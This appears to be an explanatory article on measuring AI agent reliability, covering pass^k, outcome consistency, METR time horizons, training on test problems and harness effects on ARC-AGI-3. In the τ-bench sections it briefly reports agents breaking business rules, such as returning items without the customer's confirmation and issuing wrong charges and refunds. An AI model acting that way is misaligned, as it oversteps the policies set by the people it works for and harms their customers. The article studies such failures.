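To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task $n$ times, counts the successes $c$, and calculates the share of all possible groups of $k$ runs in which every run succeeded, $\binom{c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$. If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, 28 of the 45 possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 62%. Squaring the 80% success rate gives 64%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average. Estimating pass^8 by counting groups takes at least eight runs of every task.

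### Customer service in 2024

Pass^k comes from *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark of 115 customer-service tasks for a shop and 50 for an airline. A second language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see and that allow only one correct outcome. The agent succeeds if it leaves the database in exactly the right state and its messages contain the information the customer needed. It can pass even if it breaks the shop's rules by returning an item without asking the customer to confirm.

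GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's best models, solved about 61% of the shop tasks and 35% of the airline tasks. Its pass^8 on the shop tasks was about 25%. Pass^8 would have been about 2% if GPT-4o had a 61% chance of solving each task, and 61% if it always solved some tasks and never solved the rest. So it seems to have solved some tasks nearly every time and others only occasionally. Some of this inconsistency may come from the simulated customer, who words the same request differently in each run, though real customers also vary their wording.

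### Fifteen models, five runs per task

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid 2026. The newest included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents attempted each task in two benchmarks five times. The first, GAIA, has 165 tasks that involve searching the web and working with files. From the second, τ-bench's airline section, the researchers used only 26 tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. If a task's answer key is wrong, an agent that answers correctly fails every time, and the task appears to be beyond the agent's ability.

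Their measure of *outcome consistency* on a task with success rate $p$ is

$$(2p-1)^2 = 1 - 4p(1-p)$$

which is Rutherford and colleagues' measure of inconsistency turned upside down and rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Averaged over tasks, it is 0.64 for the first invented agent and 1 for the second. With only five runs per task, the first agent would appear slightly more consistent than it is, at about 0.71 on average.

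Outcome consistency was low for all 15 models, and the newest ones were not reliably more consistent across both benchmarks. Agents mostly used the same kinds of actions from run to run, but in different orders.

Rabanser and colleagues also combined consistency, *robustness* and *predictability* into an overall reliability score. Robustness is how well an agent copes with faulty tools, changed data formats and reworded instructions. Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose steadily, while the overall reliability score improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

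This is fairly good evidence that higher accuracy does not automatically bring consistency, but there are reasons to be cautious about the slow rise of the overall score. Two of the three robustness measures were already close to their maximum for most models, so they had little room to rise. The researchers also switched off random sampling for the older models but could not do so for reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, because users cannot change this setting. Some of the newer models may therefore look less consistent than they would have under equal conditions.

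Outcome consistency can also fall when an agent gets better. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 5% to 50%, its outcome consistency drops from 0.81 to 0, because an agent that nearly always fails counts as consistent. This may partly explain why smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so. Pass^k, by contrast, never falls when success rates rise. *SEATauBench* (2026), a version of the customer-service test in Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by pass@1, which gives 0.48 and 1 for the two invented agents and about 0.41 for GPT-4o in 2024. But this ratio also depends on accuracy. An agent with the same success rate $p$ on every task gets a ratio of $p^{k-1}$, so it can look more consistent just by becoming more accurate.

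Rabanser and colleagues accept that a sufficiently capable agent would not need a separate measure of reliability, but only if its accuracy is perfect. An average slightly below 100% still limits how inconsistent an agent can be. An agent that averages 99% must have a pass^8 of at least 92%. But at an average of 61%, as with GPT-4o in the shop, pass^8 could be anything from 2% to 61%. Researchers also keep replacing easy benchmarks with harder ones, where averages are lower.

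A company can work around unreliable agents if it knows which tasks they will fail. Recent models have become better at estimating their overall success rate. On GAIA, however, they did not get noticeably better at identifying which tasks they had failed, and some of the latest got worse. An agent that gets 80% of its answers right might correctly report 80% confidence on average without helping its user find the wrong ones.

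Recent models also broke fewer rules in the airline tasks. Most violations were not severe, and the most common were wrong charges and refunds. Rabanser and colleagues leave violations out of the overall score so that good results elsewhere can't hide a rare but serious one. Their test is too small to find very rare violations. By the rule of three, an agent that completed all 130 airline runs without a serious violation could still commit one in about 2% of runs. The rate could be even higher, because the rule assumes independent trials and the 130 runs are five repeats of 26 tasks.

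### Time horizons at 50% and 80%

METR, a nonprofit institute that evaluates AI models, times human experts on a set of tasks, mainly in software. For each model, it then fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to the time a task takes a person. The *50% time horizon* is the human task length at which the curve predicts that the model will succeed half the time. It is not how long the model works, since models are usually faster than people on tasks they complete.

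METR has published these estimates, among others:

| Model | Version of the task suite | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 1.1 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Original | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 1.1 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes |

By this measure, reliability has improved greatly. GPT-4 could do four-minute tasks about half the time, and three years later Claude Opus 4.6 could do one-hour tasks about 80% of the time. Between these two models, the 80% horizon grew roughly 100-fold and the 50% horizon more than 200-fold. This suggests that reliability lagged somewhat, but two models are too few to establish that, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the two trends as very similar.

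Even 80% is not very reliable. If someone gives an agent five tasks at its 80% horizon, and the results are independent, all five will succeed only a third of the time. We can work out what a stricter standard would imply by writing METR's type of curve as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^b}$$

where $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $b$ sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The two figures for Claude Opus 4.5 give $b \approx 0.58$, and the curve then reaches 99% at about seven seconds. This is an extrapolation, not a measurement. METR does not report a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could change the answer a lot.

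An 80% horizon is also an average over tasks, so it doesn't show whether a model always fails the same tasks or sometimes fails all of them. In METR's tests on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR normally runs each task six times, and a model that succeeds on a task 90% of the time has a 53% chance of passing all six runs. GPT-5 may therefore occasionally fail some of the tasks it passed in every run.

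These estimates are rough. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's original 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%, so the table's figure for Claude Opus 4.6 is probably too high. Alexander Barry, a statistician who does some work with METR, built an alternative statistical model that gave 80% horizons about twice as long for recent models. The estimated gap between the 50% and 80% horizons therefore depends partly on the statistical model.

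Long tasks are the weakest part of the data. The suite that METR (2026) introduced in January has 228 tasks. Of these, 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those 31. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. That was still the last update logged in METR's data file on 6 October 2026, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The same file put Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at about 4.9 hours, with a narrower interval of 2.7 to 10.4 hours.

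### Training on the test questions

In October 2025, Chen and colleagues asked whether testing on unseen problems still tells us much about language models trained by reinforcement learning. They trained one copy of a model on a benchmark's training problems and another copy on its test problems, then gave both the test. The *Oracle Performance Gap* is

$$\text{OPG} = \frac{P_{\text{test}} - P_{\text{train}}}{P_{\text{test}}}$$

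where $P_{\text{test}}$ is the test accuracy of the copy that trained on the test problems, and $P_{\text{train}}$ is that of the copy that trained on the ordinary training problems. These are the results for a version of Qwen2.5, an openly available model, with about 7 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Before training | Trained on training problems | Trained on test problems | OPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
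| GSM8K (school maths) | 88.4% | 91.7% | 91.9% | 0.16% |
| MATH (harder maths) | 68.8% | 74.0% | 74.0% | −0.05% |
| DeepScaler (compiled from public sources) | 35.7% | 42.4% | 42.6% | 0.66% |
| HeadQA (healthcare exams) | 52.2% | 75.2% | 75.6% | 0.53% |

Seeing the test problems in advance made almost no difference. When the researchers instead trained the model to imitate written solutions, the gap was about 5% on GSM8K and between 32% and 36% on the other three. They conclude that the test problems are so similar to the training problems that these benchmarks can no longer measure progress in generalisation.

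The copy that trained on the MATH test problems still got 26% of them wrong, so it clearly had not memorised the answers. A small gap may mean only that this kind of training causes little memorisation. The gap would also be small if the model had learned the skill designers hope for, one that works equally well on both sets.

*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports a similar finding but interprets it more favorably. A model was trained with reinforcement learning on half of a MATH test set, without the correct answers, and then tested on both halves. Its scores on the two halves were nearly identical, which the paper presents as evidence against overfitting. Under either interpretation, a small gap shows only that a model does about as well on new problems of the same kind, so testing whether it can do more requires different kinds of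 problems.

### Harder, less familiar and deliberately false problems

Chen and colleagues ran three such tests. In the first, they divided MATH into five levels of difficulty and trained a separate model on each. Models trained on hard problems also did well on easy ones, but those trained on easy problems did badly on hard ones. Their average scores over all five levels were nearly the same, so the average hid this difference. But in a follow-up, where they chose each model's best version by its score on a balanced test set, the models trained on the hardest levels also had the highest averages.

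For the second test, they trained models on 2,000 very similar problems and tested them on five sets of 80 problems, with each set less like the training problems than the one before. The table shows the change in accuracy from the untrained model, in percentage points.

| Model | Most similar | 2nd set | 3rd set | 4th set | Least similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion parameters | +2.25 | +1.25 | 0.00 | −1.00 | −3.75 |
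| 7 billion parameters | +7.25 | +6.50 | +5.00 | +1.25 | −2.50 |

A fall of 2.5 points is only two problems out of 80, which would be weak evidence on its own. The steady decline in both models is more convincing. But the training set was deliberately narrow, and a model trained on more varied problems might not lose accuracy on distant ones.

The third test replaced a familiar rule with a false one, such as a different order of arithmetic operations, and told the model to apply it. The larger model's accuracy dropped from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2%, and the smaller model's dropped from 64.2% to 36.0%. In one example, the model ignored the new rule and calculated in the usual order. Three reviewers checked 50 of the altered problems and judged about 95% to be solvable, so faulty problems can't explain most of the drop. But the main results don't include scores from before reinforcement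 learning, so we can't tell whether the training caused this weakness or just failed to remove it.

All three tests used small models that are now far behind the best. The tests show that a model can score well on a benchmark and still have these weaknesses, but they are poor evidence of how current frontier models would do.

### The software around the model

ARC-AGI-3 tests much newer models on unfamiliar problems. It is a collection of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out both the rules and the goal. People can solve all of the games. The score reflects both the share of games solved and the number of actions the player needs.

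In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored both 62.7% and 99.9% on the same set of games, which are not fully public. The difference came from the *harness*, the software that passes information between the model and the game. With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one turn to the next and condenses long conversations so that the model can reuse earlier work. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports scores for six settings of how much the model reasons:

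| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the second harness than with maximum reasoning in the first.

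A language model receives only the earlier observations that the harness gives it, so the harness is part of the policy. Like the robot that has no record of which door it tried, an agent that loses its earlier reasoning may repeat an experiment.

Comparisons between models therefore need to use the same harness. A widely repeated comparison put Astra's 99.9% against 7.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but Sol's score came from the Standard harness. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported that keeping the reasoning and condensing the conversation tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's scores. Strands Agents, which makes software for building agents, later reported 99.95% for Claude Opus 5 using its own harness, compared with 30.16% on the official leaderboard. This is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's tests because it is a vendor's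 claim about its own product.

The Provider Adapter results are strong evidence that a current agent can handle new games of this type, and the narrow range of scores across the six settings suggests it does so fairly consistently. However, one score per setting is not enough to calculate pass^k. The games are also deterministic and have fixed goals, as ARC Prize notes, whereas an airline customer may phrase the same request differently every time.

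A harness can also change after a test. If a company updates how its agent stores earlier messages, a tester has to start counting failures again, just as if the model had been retrained.
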